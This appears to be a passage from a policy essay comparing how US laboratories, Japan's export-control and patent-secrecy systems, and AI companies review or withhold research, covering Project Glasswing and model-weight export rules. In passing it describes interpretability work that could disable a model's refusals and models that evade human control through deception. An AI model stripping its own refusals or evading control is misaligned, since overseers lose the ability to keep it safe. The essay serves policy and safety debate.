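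Joint research leaves another gap, because an institute could follow the rules and still pass technology to someone under a foreign government's direction. If AIST shares listed technology with a university in Japan, and the professor who receives it falls into a specified category, the law normally treats this as a transfer from AIST to the university and then from the university to its own employee. Neither step needs a licence. A licence may be needed if the research contract names the professor, or if the university took the technology to get around the rules. AIST would have to consider the university's students separately, because the university doesn't employ them.

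### What an institute can publish without a licence

Three exemptions matter most for research. The first covers technology that is already public and acts meant to make technology public. Scientists don't need a licence to submit a paper to a journal, send it to the journal's referees, present it at an open conference or put it on a free website. Programs whose source code is public are exempt too. METI's letter to the education ministry, *「安全保障貿易に係る機微技術管理ガイダンス（大学・研究機関用）第五版」の大学等への周知について（依頼）* (2025), repeats the point about papers and talks. The guidance doesn't mention open weights, but weights that anyone can download for free would probably qualify on the same reasoning.

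Before publication, this exemption is narrower than the American one, which covers manuscripts sent to co-authors. Japan's exemption doesn't cover sharing the contents of a submitted paper with selected people abroad, because those contents aren't yet public. It also doesn't cover an optional review by a foreign colleague outside the journal's own process. The authors would need a licence for either if the technology was on the list.

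The second exemption covers basic scientific research, which METI defines as work mainly intended to discover the principles behind natural phenomena and not aimed at designing or making a specific product. METI's examples are particle theory and research on how the universe formed. The American exemption for fundamental research is considerably broader because it also includes applied research. A study of why neural networks learn might not count as research on a natural phenomenon, and a project to build a better model for a company would be even less likely to qualify for the exemption.

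The third exemption lets inventors disclose the minimum information necessary to apply for a patent.

The law therefore leaves an institute very little to review in a finished paper, so its reviewers have to look at what the authors share besides the paper. METI gives the example of a scientist who intends to publish a chemical formula, which doesn't exempt the unpublished production methods and conditions behind it. Drafts, closed seminars and confidential data can need a licence for the same reason.

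METI asks scientists to think about what they publish, because some results could help develop weapons of mass destruction. It suggests that institutes include research ethics in their internal rules, and points to the code of conduct of the Science Council of Japan, the country's main body representing scientists. But METI states that this is not a legal duty. The AIST regulation has no separate step for clearing manuscripts, though an internal manual covers much of the detailed procedure. An institute that wanted to withhold a dangerous paper would have to rely on its own rules or on some other law.

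If an AIST group invented the cheaper training method from the previous section's example, the researchers would probably find no matching entry in the list check. They would still have to consider the catch-all rule before showing unpublished code to a visitor from a Chinese university, and might need a licence if the university was on the End User List. But they could post the paper and code online without a licence, and the visitor could download both. Under the US Risk Matrix, a reviewer might at least have put the method on a watch list.

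### Secrecy for patent applications

Patenting is the only route to publication where the Japanese government has a formal process for keeping an invention secret. Japan had a secret-patent system before the Second World War but abolished it in 1948 on the orders of the Allied occupation. As of January 2022, Japan, Argentina and Mexico were the only G20 countries without such a system, according to *特許出願の非公開に関する制度の概要* (2023), a newsletter from the Japanese patent firm Tsukuni & Associates. The Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022 created a new system, which took effect on 1 May 2024.

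The Japan Patent Office (JPO) screens applications first, looking for inventions in 25 technical fields that the government defines by international patent class. For ten of these fields, where secrecy could seriously affect industry, an application must meet an extra condition. According to the Cabinet Office's *特定技術分野と付加要件*, the JPO can decline to refer an invention that clearly doesn't need a security review, for instance because its content is already public. Otherwise it sends the application to the Cabinet Office, which conducts the second review.

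The Japan Patent Office has three months from filing to refer an application for a second review. International applications that enter the Japanese system from abroad skip the first screening, according to *Year one of the Patent Non-Disclosure System in Japan* by AIPPI, an intellectual-property association. Applicants with inventions in the listed fields also face a temporary ban on filing abroad. The Cabinet Secretariat's 2023 plan for starting the system, *特許出願の非公開制度の運用開始に向けた検討状況について*, set the ban at up to ten months, the longest officials expected both reviews to take.

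These limits shouldn't delay publication much for an applicant whose invention the Cabinet Office clears, because the reviews should finish well before the patent application would normally become public, 18 months after filing. The wait before filing abroad could be more inconvenient.

If the Cabinet Office decides that publishing an invention would pose a serious risk to the security of the country and its people, it can make a "security designation". This suspends publication of the application and any decision to grant or refuse the patent, and restricts the applicant's use and disclosure of the invention. *特許出願非公開制度の概要*, an overview of the system, notes that it also benefits inventors, because those who had avoided filing for security reasons can now secure priority over later applicants without making the invention public. The Cabinet Office's *経済安全保障推進法の特許出願の非公開に関する制度のＱ＆Ａ* (2023) confirms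 that the government also compensates losses that result from a designation.

AI doesn't appear to be listed as a separate field. The nearest entry in the Cabinet Secretariat's *特許出願の非公開制度の運用開始に向けた検討状況について（参考資料）* (2023), a draft of the fields, covers drones and autonomous control. An invention falls into that field only if it also belongs to a patent class for weapons or ammunition. Software to steer an armed drone could therefore qualify. A new way to train language models would not, and its patent class would give the JPO no reason to refer it, even though the method might later help someone build the drone software.

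So far the Cabinet Office hasn't kept any invention secret under the system. In the first 11 months, the JPO referred 90 applications to the Cabinet Office, which designated none, according to the two agencies' *2024年度 特許出願の非公開に関する制度における実施状況*. Their *2025年度 特許出願の非公開に関する制度における実施状況* reports 106 referrals and again no designations in the year to March 2026. Over the two periods, the JPO also received 2,227 requests from applicants who wanted to know in advance whether they could file abroad.

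The zero is hard to interpret. Perhaps few inventions in these fields are dangerous enough to keep secret, or officials are reluctant to use a new power that obliges the government to pay compensation. The published figures don't show how many applicants withdrew during review or how many inventors never filed. Some of the later referrals may still have been awaiting a decision when the period ended.

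For AI, the bigger limitation is that a review starts only when someone applies for a patent, so it doesn't cover methods that researchers post online without seeking one.

### The AIST case and newer research-security rules

According to press reports that Hamamoto summarises, a senior AIST researcher emailed a Chinese company data in 2018 on how to synthesise an insulating gas. Police arrested the researcher in 2023, and prosecutors brought the case under the Unfair Competition Prevention Act, which protects trade secrets. In February 2025 the Tokyo District Court reportedly sentenced the researcher to two and a half years in prison, suspended for four years, and a fine of ¥2 million.

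AIST already had export controls when the email was sent. It set up a research-security unit in 2002, as its export-control head, Ikuo Shikano, recounts in *産業技術総合研究所における輸出管理の取り組み*, and its regulation took effect in 2004. But the regulation relies on researchers to report a transfer before they make it, and someone who wants to hide a transfer can send an email without reporting it. The charge concerned disclosure of a trade secret, which can be a crime whether or not the technology is on a control list. The case is therefore better evidence that unpublished data needs protection than that AIST failed to spot dangerous research.

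The Japanese government has also been adding checks on researchers and projects. Since about fiscal 2022, scientists applying for competitive public grants have generally had to disclose their other funding and outside posts. In December 2025 the Cabinet Office published a procedures manual for research security. Hamamoto describes an approach that starts with selected programmes, assesses the risk of each project and concentrates on the riskiest. This approach began to apply in fiscal 2026 to new awards in five research areas of CREST, a basic-research programme run by the Japan Science and Technology Agency.

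The government also wants more research with military uses. In July 2026 it adopted an innovation strategy that calls for "organic links" between science and national security, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt to Work with Industries, Academia on Dual-Use Tech*. It plans to set up research bases outside universities by fiscal 2030. Scientists from different institutions could work there under measures to prevent leaks.

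Both policies set precautions at the start of a project, as the American directive NSDD-189 does, so researchers know the conditions before they commit years to the work. This approach would be less useful for a general AI method whose dangers became clear only after an ordinary, open project had finished.

The American laboratories routinely check the paper itself, while Japanese export control has no such check. The two countries' patent systems are more alike, although the US system covers more inventions. *主要国の外国出願制限について* (2024), a comparison of foreign-filing rules, describes a US licensing requirement that applies to inventions made in the country, not just those in listed fields.

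| System | What triggers review | Who reviews | Time limit | Effect on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US laboratory review | Plan to release a paper, data or software | Laboratory specialists, sometimes a federal agency | Before release | Laboratory can clear, change, delay or withhold it |
| Japanese export control | Plan to share technology abroad, with a non-resident, or with a resident in a specified category | Researcher and institute; METI if a licence is necessary | Before the transfer | None for papers meant for the public; can restrict earlier sharing |
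| US patent secrecy | Patent application | Patent office and security agencies | Orders last up to a year and are renewable | Can freeze the application and bar disclosure |
| Japanese patent secrecy | Patent application in a listed field | JPO, then Cabinet Office | 3 months for referral; foreign-filing ban of up to 10 months | Can suspend the application and restrict disclosure; no designations by March 2026 |

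## The case for reviewing AI research as laboratories review theirs

AI researchers routinely post their methods, and often their code, online for anyone to use. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) gives a reason to check some of this work before publication: sharing every new capability by default "increases the power of tools available to malicious actors". Nobody can recall a paper once it is out, but delaying it keeps the option to publish later. If a check is quick and stops very few papers, the field loses little and might avoid a serious mistake.

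The 2018 report had 26 authors, from universities, OpenAI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and elsewhere. They suggested exploring "pre-publication risk assessment in technical areas of special concern", such as computer security and attacks on machine-learning systems, and noted that biotechnology and computer security already had similar checks. But they left open whether it was too early for such checks in AI, since few critical systems used it and nobody knew which research mattered most for security. AI is now used far more widely, but it is much less clear whether reviewers can identify the dangerous research.

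Some researchers acted without waiting for a common procedure. In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley no longer published everything it found, according to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), because it worried that open papers could speed progress towards a superintelligent machine that nobody could control. In 2021 Partnership on AI's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* project made six recommendations for publishing new research in ways that keep its benefits and reduce its harms, which it treated as a job for the whole research community.

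Recent proposals differ a lot in what they would restrict. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) draws on biosecurity's publication norms and controls on access to dangerous technology. It suggests that funders and institutions might require safety evaluations and audit logs for AI agents that can use biological design or hacking tools. In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) want research institutions to have a veto over military and other abusive uses of AI, with thresholds set beforehand, a right of appeal and protection from retaliation. The veto would apply to transfer and deployment, "not inquiry or publication", though they also say an institution could delay publication for a risk assessment.

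*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes much further. Under this draft treaty, governments would limit large training runs, track AI chips and ban some AI research. The paper accepts that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but argues that to prevent superintelligence, the "narrow set of research" aimed at creating it "must be stopped".

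On past trends, more efficient training methods cut the computation needed to train a model to a given level to a third each year. A treaty that covered clusters of 10,000 chips would therefore have to cover clusters of about 370 chips after three years to catch equally capable models. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer alone, the design behind most current language models, cut the computation needed by an estimated factor of 7.2.

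Even someone who doubts the treaty's view of superintelligence could accept this argument about efficiency. Any safeguard that relies on dangerous models being expensive gets weaker each time someone publishes a way to make them much cheaper. But a ban on research would need inspectors, intelligence gathering and interviews with scientists. A proposal in the *AI 2040 transparency plan* would be stricter still about what leaves an AI datacentre, allowing out only partly redacted reports that both sides have approved, weights going to the datacentres that run them, and the researchers themselves. Checking finished work before release is far milder than either.

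These proposals draw mostly on biosecurity, computer security and arms control. The national laboratories can add a model of routine review for ordinary research, in which reviewers clear most work for release and concentrate on the exceptions.

### What AI companies already hold back

AI companies already withhold research, so a review procedure would partly replace private decisions that outsiders can't examine. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), which quotes the story, describes a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers also often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher couldn't imagine the company releasing "the transformer papers" now.

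The newspaper relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that DeepMind reportedly withheld both results that made Google's models look weak and research on weaknesses in OpenAI's.

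These reasons look mainly commercial. Someone screening for safety would have little reason to suppress a result just because it embarrassed Google. They might well delay a paper on a weakness in OpenAI's models, but they would tell OpenAI about the weakness in the meantime.

Anthropic withholds information for more mixed reasons. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The month after the update, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence in the assessment that the evaluators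 had found most informative.

Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A company would have reason to withhold such information whether it thought a race between developers was dangerous or wanted to win the race.

The motive for secrecy affects how long it should last and who should be told. A company can keep a trade secret for as long as it makes money, without explaining why. A safety hold should end once the danger has passed, and people who can reduce the danger should hear about it early. Brundage and colleagues warned that misuse concerns "should not be used as an excuse" for secrecy when the real motive is competition. They wanted anyone introducing new restrictions to give their reasons publicly.

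Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether any findings depended heavily on it. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and it was free to share its main conclusions about risk. Readers can't check those conclusions themselves, but they know roughly how much they haven't seen. The reported DeepMind embargo gives outsiders no such information.

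### What could carry over from the laboratories

Written thresholds may be the most useful part of laboratory review to copy. A laboratory scientist who disagrees with a yellow label can dispute a specific entry in the Risk Matrix, while a researcher who must persuade several senior colleagues may not know what would satisfy them. Written criteria also let outsiders object. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* calls security review of frontier models before release "reasonable in principle", but criticises the US government for not publishing how it chose which organisations got early access.

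Thresholds for AI would go out of date quickly. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a computation limit is nine times too high after two years. The thresholds would probably need revising at least once a year, as the matrix is.

Reviewers of AI research would often be unsure whether to restrict a method. The matrix's yellow category would give them a watch list for these cases, so they could allow the first paper to be published, see what other groups do with the method, and examine the next paper more closely. Otherwise they would have to either clear the method completely or restrict it on thin evidence.

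The researchers' own institution should make the first judgement, because its staff understand the work and no outside agency could read every AI paper. Many researchers now get little help with this. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) surveyed people who work on language technology. Of the 48 who completed the survey, 77% thought misuse was somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. Almost a third took no steps to prevent it, and only 37.5% felt positive about their institution's support. The sample was small and mostly academic. People who cared about misuse were probably more likely to finish the survey, so the share of all researchers who take no steps could easily be higher.

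The institution would then pass only its hardest cases to an outside reviewer. A company that released 500 papers a year would escalate four of them at the rate Los Alamos sent papers to the Pentagon's review office in 2024, or 40 at Livermore's rate. These numbers give only a rough sense of scale, since they are weak evidence of how much AI research is dangerous.

Holds on publication should expire, just as a red laboratory manuscript loses its special marking when the laboratory approves it for release. Otherwise a paper can stay secret simply because nobody reviews it again. With an expiry date, anyone who wants to keep the paper secret for longer has to justify it.

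Review should also start with the project, as it does at Berkeley Lab. The obvious time for an AI company to do this is when it decides which experiments get scarce computing time. A later check is still needed. Kaffee and colleagues found that researchers mostly considered misuse while choosing ideas and writing papers, and noted that potential harms are often clearer once the code or model exists.

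### Warning people who can respond

Delaying publication achieves little if nobody uses the time. Laboratory reviewers mainly protect information, and they have no regular step for warning the people it could be used against. In computer security, by contrast, someone who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker privately and waits for a fix before publishing.

In June 2024 a group of policy researchers proposed something similar for AI, which they called coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities. It has three roles:

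- **Finders** discover that a model can do something dangerous. They could be the developer's own staff, evaluators under contract, government testers or independent researchers.
- **A coordinator**, preferably inside the US government, collects the reports, sorts them by seriousness and passes on the important ones.
- **Defenders** act on them. Depending on the danger, they could be government agencies, AI developers, providers of computing power or companies that make DNA to order.

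Suppose a developer discovers partway through training that its model has become much better at breaking into the software that runs power stations. The developer tells the coordinator, who alerts the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA confirms the result and informs the National Security Council, while the developer tightens security around the model. Agencies and the developer then use the model to find and fix flaws in critical infrastructure. In the proposal's scenario, a hostile country builds a similar model a year later but can do very little with it.

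The story is hypothetical, and it assumes that the evaluators recognise the danger and that the agencies can fix the flaws in time. Developers also have reasons not to report. They may fear that officials will leak trade secrets, or that testing for a dangerous ability could itself break the law. An independent researcher might not know whom to call. Under the proposal, the government would create a single place for reports and legally protect the people who make them.

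The scheme was meant mainly for capabilities found in a model, but it would also work for a paper or a piece of code if defenders could do something about it. It would also help distinguish holds made for safety from those made for commercial reasons, since a company that cites safety but doesn't want to tell any defenders would need to explain why.

### Criteria based on harm

The Department of Energy built the Risk Matrix to protect American competitiveness, not to catch misuse, so reviewers of AI research can't simply copy its tables. They could still use its procedure, which would work in much the same way with different questions.

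| Issue | Question under the Risk Matrix | Question under criteria based on harm |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence | Could sharing this damage US economic interests? | What serious harm could someone do with this that they couldn't do before? |
| Recipient | Does the recipient come from a country of risk? | Could anyone misuse it, including people at home? |
| Maturity | Is it close to deployment or sale? | Does it already work well enough to misuse? |
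| Before release | Has the laboratory protected its intellectual property? | Have defenders had a chance to prepare? |

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked, contains a starting list of concerns: models that could make it substantially easier for non-experts to create or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, that could automate powerful cyberattacks, or that could evade human control through deception. The matrix's biology tables already include a few criteria of this kind.

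The new criteria would be harder to apply. A company can estimate what a patent is worth, but nobody can reliably put a value on a small increase in the chance of a biological attack. Reviewers would also have to consider the harm of withholding research, since delaying a paper on safeguards may leave other developers' models vulnerable. And the executive order's list wouldn't cover a much cheaper training method, which isn't a weapon or a cyberattack but could help people build models for either. The criteria would need another entry for work that makes the listed dangers much easier to create.

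### An illustrative procedure

The procedure below is only an illustration of how an AI company could put these parts together. The time limits are assumptions.

1. When a project gets its computing budget, the lead researcher describes what each planned output could help someone do. A trained colleague from another team colours each one green, yellow or red, using written criteria based on harm.
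2. The team releases green outputs without another check, unless the results turn out very different from the plan.
3. The colleague looks at yellow outputs again when they are finished. If the team hears nothing within ten working days, it can publish.
4. Red outputs go to a panel with at least one outside specialist. The panel can clear an output, ask for changes, release part of it or hold it for up to 90 days. It has to write down the harm it is worried about, and commercial reasons don't count.
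5. If the panel orders a hold, it tells a government coordinator, who alerts defenders.
6. The hold lapses after 90 days unless an outside body renews it. Researchers can appeal to the same body.
7. Every year the company publishes how many outputs it cleared, changed and held, and updates the criteria.

The company could still keep trade secrets, but it would have to label them as trade secrets. An American company would also need legal advice on how each hold affected its position under the export regulations.

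Suppose interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, find the internal signals that make a language model refuse dangerous requests. Developers could use the finding to make refusals more reliable, but someone with a copy of an open-weight model could use it to turn refusals off. In the survey by Kaffee and colleagues, people who worked on interpretability rated its vulnerability to misuse at 3.0 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.3 for applications of language technology.

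The reviewer would probably rate the paper green and a ready-made tool for removing refusals yellow or red. The group could then publish its explanation and evidence immediately while the reviewer assessed the tool. If the paper described the method in enough detail that anyone could rebuild the tool in an afternoon, holding back the tool would be pointless, and the reviewer would have to judge the two together.

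A paper describing a method that cuts training costs tenfold would contain about two years of progress at the historical rate. It would count as red under the extra entry for work that makes listed dangers cheaper, even though the researchers had tested the method only on harmless text.

Keeping a training method secret would be difficult. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) explain that training methods leak more easily than weights because they also exist in documents, messages and people's heads. Someone can give one away in a casual conversation or a conference talk. The report lists 44 ways such insights can leak, and its main defence is to limit how many people know the whole method. Its lower levels of protection resemble good industry practice, but the highest could involve isolated facilities and restrictions on researchers' travel.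 The report leaves companies to decide which insights deserve such protection.

So a 90-day hold on the paper would do little unless the company also protected the method internally. Defenders could do little during the hold either, because a cheaper training method doesn't expose a particular flaw for them to fix. But the company would have a strong commercial reason to want the hold. The panel should probably let it lapse unless someone could name a specific danger that more time would reduce.

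The weights of a model that is very good at finding software flaws would be rated red. During the hold, the company could give software makers and CISA supervised access to the model, so they could start fixing the worst flaws before attackers had it. The company could also publish a general account of the model's abilities.

The 90-day limit works for papers, because a forgotten paper should eventually come out, but it is a problem for model weights. Weights that could still help someone attack a hospital shouldn't become public just because an outside body missed a deadline. The company would need the panel's approval before releasing them. The panel should still review the case every 90 days, because if another developer has published a model that is just as good at finding flaws, there may be little left to protect.

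## The case for open research, and the case for controlling access to models

Some researchers who object to pre-publication review think AI research should stay open because reviewing papers does more harm than good. Others accept that AI can be dangerous, but they would let anyone read about a dangerous model and restrict only who can use it.

### Leaving research open

Readers outside a research group catch mistakes that the group misses. In June 2025 researchers at Apple reported that "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, failed on puzzles above a certain difficulty. Within days Alex Lawsen pointed out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that some of the puzzles had no solution, so the models had been marked wrong for not solving them. A reviewer looking only for dangerous content could easily have cleared the paper without noticing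 the error.

*Bring us your LLMs* (2025), an editorial in *Nature*, argued for outside scrutiny of AI models when the journal published a peer-reviewed paper on DeepSeek-R1. The referees had wanted more information about safety, and DeepSeek, a Chinese company, added details of how it had tested the model. But it had released the model's weights eight months before the paper was published, so the review improved the paper without affecting the release.

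Supporters of pre-publication review can reply that referees could do this work in confidence before release, as METR did with Anthropic's internal evidence. That only partly answers the objection, because a company chooses its confidential reviewers, and Apple would probably not have thought to choose Lawsen. Permanent secrecy would prevent criticism from strangers, but a 90-day hold would only delay it.

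The second argument is that safety researchers outside the big companies need published work to build on. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which put AI model weights on the US control list, exempted published weights partly for this reason. Small independent groups use them to study whether models are safe and trustworthy, and to develop defences against cyberattacks. The Trump administration abandoned that rule four months later but took a similar view in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which calls open models essential for academic research.

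Both documents discuss models, but the argument applies to methods too. If one company finds a way to detect when a model is lying and keeps it secret, other companies can't use it on their models. Reviewers might also delay safety work more than other work, as the Risk Matrix's stricter entries for biosecurity safeguards suggest.

Safety research can also make AI more powerful. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI systems from human feedback, hoping it would help the systems do what people want. OpenAI later used the approach to turn a language model into ChatGPT, and a commercial race followed. A reviewer therefore couldn't simply exempt all work labeled safety research. The reviewer could set a shorter deadline for such work, or share it with other developers before the public, but a university group with no contacts at those companies would still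 have to wait.

Small groups would also find review harder to carry out. If a careful check takes one working day, a company that publishes 500 papers a year needs two or three full-time reviewers, which it can easily pay for. A university group that publishes five needs only a week of someone's time, but that person has to understand both the research and how people might misuse it, and many groups have no such person.

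Small organisations also have the most to gain from what others publish. A 2024 notice in the US Federal Register described small businesses, academic institutions and underfunded entrepreneurs as users of open models. In 2025 the chief executive of Iris.ai, a Norwegian company that makes AI tools for researchers, warned that DeepMind's new publication restrictions threatened innovation.

One reply is that review could cover only organisations with large computing budgets. This would exempt most universities, but it would miss dangerous work that needs little computing, such as a simple way to strip a model's safeguards. A better reply is that open publication favours large firms too. A company with 100,000 processors can start using a new training method as soon as it reads the paper, while most university groups can only run a small version. Keeping the method secret would still help whichever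 company found it, so neither policy does much to narrow the gap between large firms and universities.

Finally, secrecy in one country doesn't stop researchers elsewhere from publishing. If American reviewers hold back a paper and a Chinese laboratory publishes the same result, the Americans have lost the credit and the outside criticism for little benefit. In December 2026, after the US National Security Agency reportedly asked AI companies to pause their cryptography research, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. The Bureau of Industry and Security accepted a version of this argument for models in 2025, when it chose not to control those below a certain size because foreign developers already offered similar ones, so a control "would be ineffective".

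This is a good reason to release a result that foreign researchers already have or will soon have, but a much weaker reason to release one that puts its discoverers a year ahead. Governments could also agree to hold back the same kinds of results, as they already do when they revise export-control lists together, though an agreement without China would not help much with AI.

Leaving all research open doesn't deal with findings that are dangerous in themselves. When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, it described three that the software's maintainers had already fixed. For many of the others, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it published only a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the details. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but Anthropic can later publish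 the details and prove that it had them when it published the hash.

Even strong supporters of open research could accept this arrangement, because Anthropic promised to reveal each flaw once it was fixed. But the human body can't be updated like software, so if an AI system worked out how to make a virus more contagious, nobody could say when it would become safe to publish the method. Supporters of openness can make an exception for cases like this, but someone would have to read papers before publication to decide which ones qualify.

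### Controlling the model and publishing the paper

The main reason to control models and leave papers alone is that a criminal who reads a paper about a hacking model still has to build it, whereas one who gets access to the model can use it immediately. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued in 2025 that someone who obtains a model's architecture and code can't do much without the weights, and can't train their own weights without thousands of advanced chips. If that is right, a country can let its scientists publish freely as long as it guards the weights and the chips.

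The argument applies better to criminals than to governments, because a government may have thousands of chips. More efficient training methods would also weaken the argument, and a policy that doesn't restrict papers would let researchers publish those methods.

A developer can control access to a model by releasing it in stages. OpenAI did this with its language model GPT-2. In February 2019 it announced the model and published a paper, but released only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. It worried that people would use the largest, with 1.5 billion, to write fake news and spam or to impersonate others. OpenAI released the second version in May, the third in August and the largest in November.

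OpenAI used the time to monitor misuse and work with outside researchers, some of whom studied how extremists might retrain the model and how well software could detect its writing. By November it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, according to its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). The delay may have given people time to prepare, or the model may never have been very dangerous, and we can't tell which from one case. Either way, OpenAI could check for trouble after each release before deciding on the next, though it couldn't have taken back any version it had already published.

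Under restricted access, the developer keeps the weights and chooses who can use the model. The largest recent example is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026. It made Claude Mythos Preview available to launch partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software.

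Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It also promised a public report within 90 days. Willison (2026), a software developer, described the purpose that day as giving the whole software industry time to prepare.

Anthropic's examples show why it thought the industry needed time. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. It also found a flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

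According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic restricted access to the model but published a 244-page report on its abilities and safety, the first such report it had released without selling the model. Outsiders could read about the model in detail, but most couldn't test the report's claims.

Epoch AI, an outside research organisation, examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but the evidence was less clear on how much the model helped to find flaws in practice. The jump in exploitation gives some support for restricting access, because that is where attackers most need help.

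Defenders have fixed far fewer flaws than the AI has found. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports on a critical review of Anthropic's public ledger of AI-found flaws by the security firm VulnCheck. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, so only about 4% had a recorded fix. The ledger may leave out repairs partners quietly made to their own products. Even so, a head start is worth much less if volunteers who maintain open-source software can't keep up with the reports.

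The head start was also short. On 9 June, nine weeks after the launch, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. By October Anthropic had replaced the single restricted group with three tiers of access, and security professionals could apply for the one that suited their work. Glasswing members moved to the "Specialized Access" tier. Both changes let Anthropic sell the model widely while limiting its most dangerous uses, but only if the safeguards work and Anthropic recognises attackers who apply as security professionals.

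The complaint that paper review favours large firms applies even more strongly to restricted access. Several of the world's richest companies got Mythos Preview first, while small software firms outside the programme had to defend themselves without it. For now, Anthropic, a private company, decides who gets the best defensive tool, though it let open-source maintainers apply and suggested that an independent body might eventually take over this kind of work.

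Restricted access also fails completely if someone steals the weights, because the thief could copy them anywhere and keep using the model after Anthropic had closed every account. A developer that relies on controlling access to a model has to protect its weights for as long as the model is dangerous, which could be much longer than nine weeks.

### The attempt to license weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS tried to control the export of model weights by adding entry 4E091 to its control list. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* calls these the first export controls on model weights. The entry covered models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations, including later training such as fine-tuning.

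An exporter would have needed a licence to send such weights to any country, unless an exception applied. BIS would normally have approved applications to export to 18 partners, including Japan, and refused most others. Companies based in the United States or those partner countries could have moved weights to many other places without a licence if they met security conditions. American companies could also have kept showing the weights to their foreign employees, because the new requirement exempted them from the usual rule on deemed exports. The entry put no new restrictions on hosted access, so a customer abroad could still have queried the model.

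BIS chose computation because it was a reasonable proxy for a model's abilities, and because developers set a computing budget before they start, so a company would know in advance whether it needed a licence. This makes the rule more predictable than the Risk Matrix's "order of magnitude" test.

But training computation is a poor measure of specialised dangers. The rule's example of a worrying model was one that was trained on chemical or biological data and could help non-experts make weapons. Such models can be much smaller than a general-purpose chatbot. ESM3, a large protein model from 2024, took about 10^24 operations to train, a hundredth of the threshold. The threshold would also have become outdated quickly as training methods became more efficient.

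The entry excluded published weights, mainly because BIS knew of no open-weight model above the threshold and judged that the benefits of publishing currently outweighed the risks. The entry also allowed users to retrain a published model with up to 2 × 10^25 operations, or 25% of the operations used in the original training if that was higher. For a published model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, the limit would have been 5 × 10^25.

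A further exclusion covered closed models that were no more capable than the best published one. If a company had published a model whose abilities would normally take 3 × 10^26 operations to reach, its competitors could have exported closed models trained with less than that, even if they were above the original threshold. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a model worse than one they could download. This makes sense for preventing theft, but each powerful open release would have loosened the control, however dangerous the released model was.

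On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it. It argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with other countries. The position on model weights was unclear for a while, and Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* noted that BIS hadn't specifically addressed them.

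The entry remained in the regulations for another 18 months, until the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the rule in November 2026. The document states that the government had never enforced the rule, so there is no evidence of whether licensing model weights would have worked.

### What covers weights now

No entry on the US export control list now names AI model weights, but unpublished weights are still subject to some controls. If they match no other entry, they would ordinarily fall into a residual category called EAR99. Exporters can send EAR99 items to most places without a licence, but need one for certain embargoed countries, blacklisted organisations and weapons-related uses. This is roughly the position in December 2026.

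| What someone wants to share | US export rules |
|---|---|
| Published weights | Generally outside the regulations |
| Unpublished weights | No entry of their own; licence needed for some destinations, users and uses, or if another entry matches |
| Access to a hosted model | No general licensing rule for models; the government can try to restrict a particular model by order |
| Advanced chips for a data centre that rents large amounts of computing to Chinese companies | Licence needed |

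A company planning to send an ordinary language model's weights to a subsidiary in Japan would therefore probably not need a licence.

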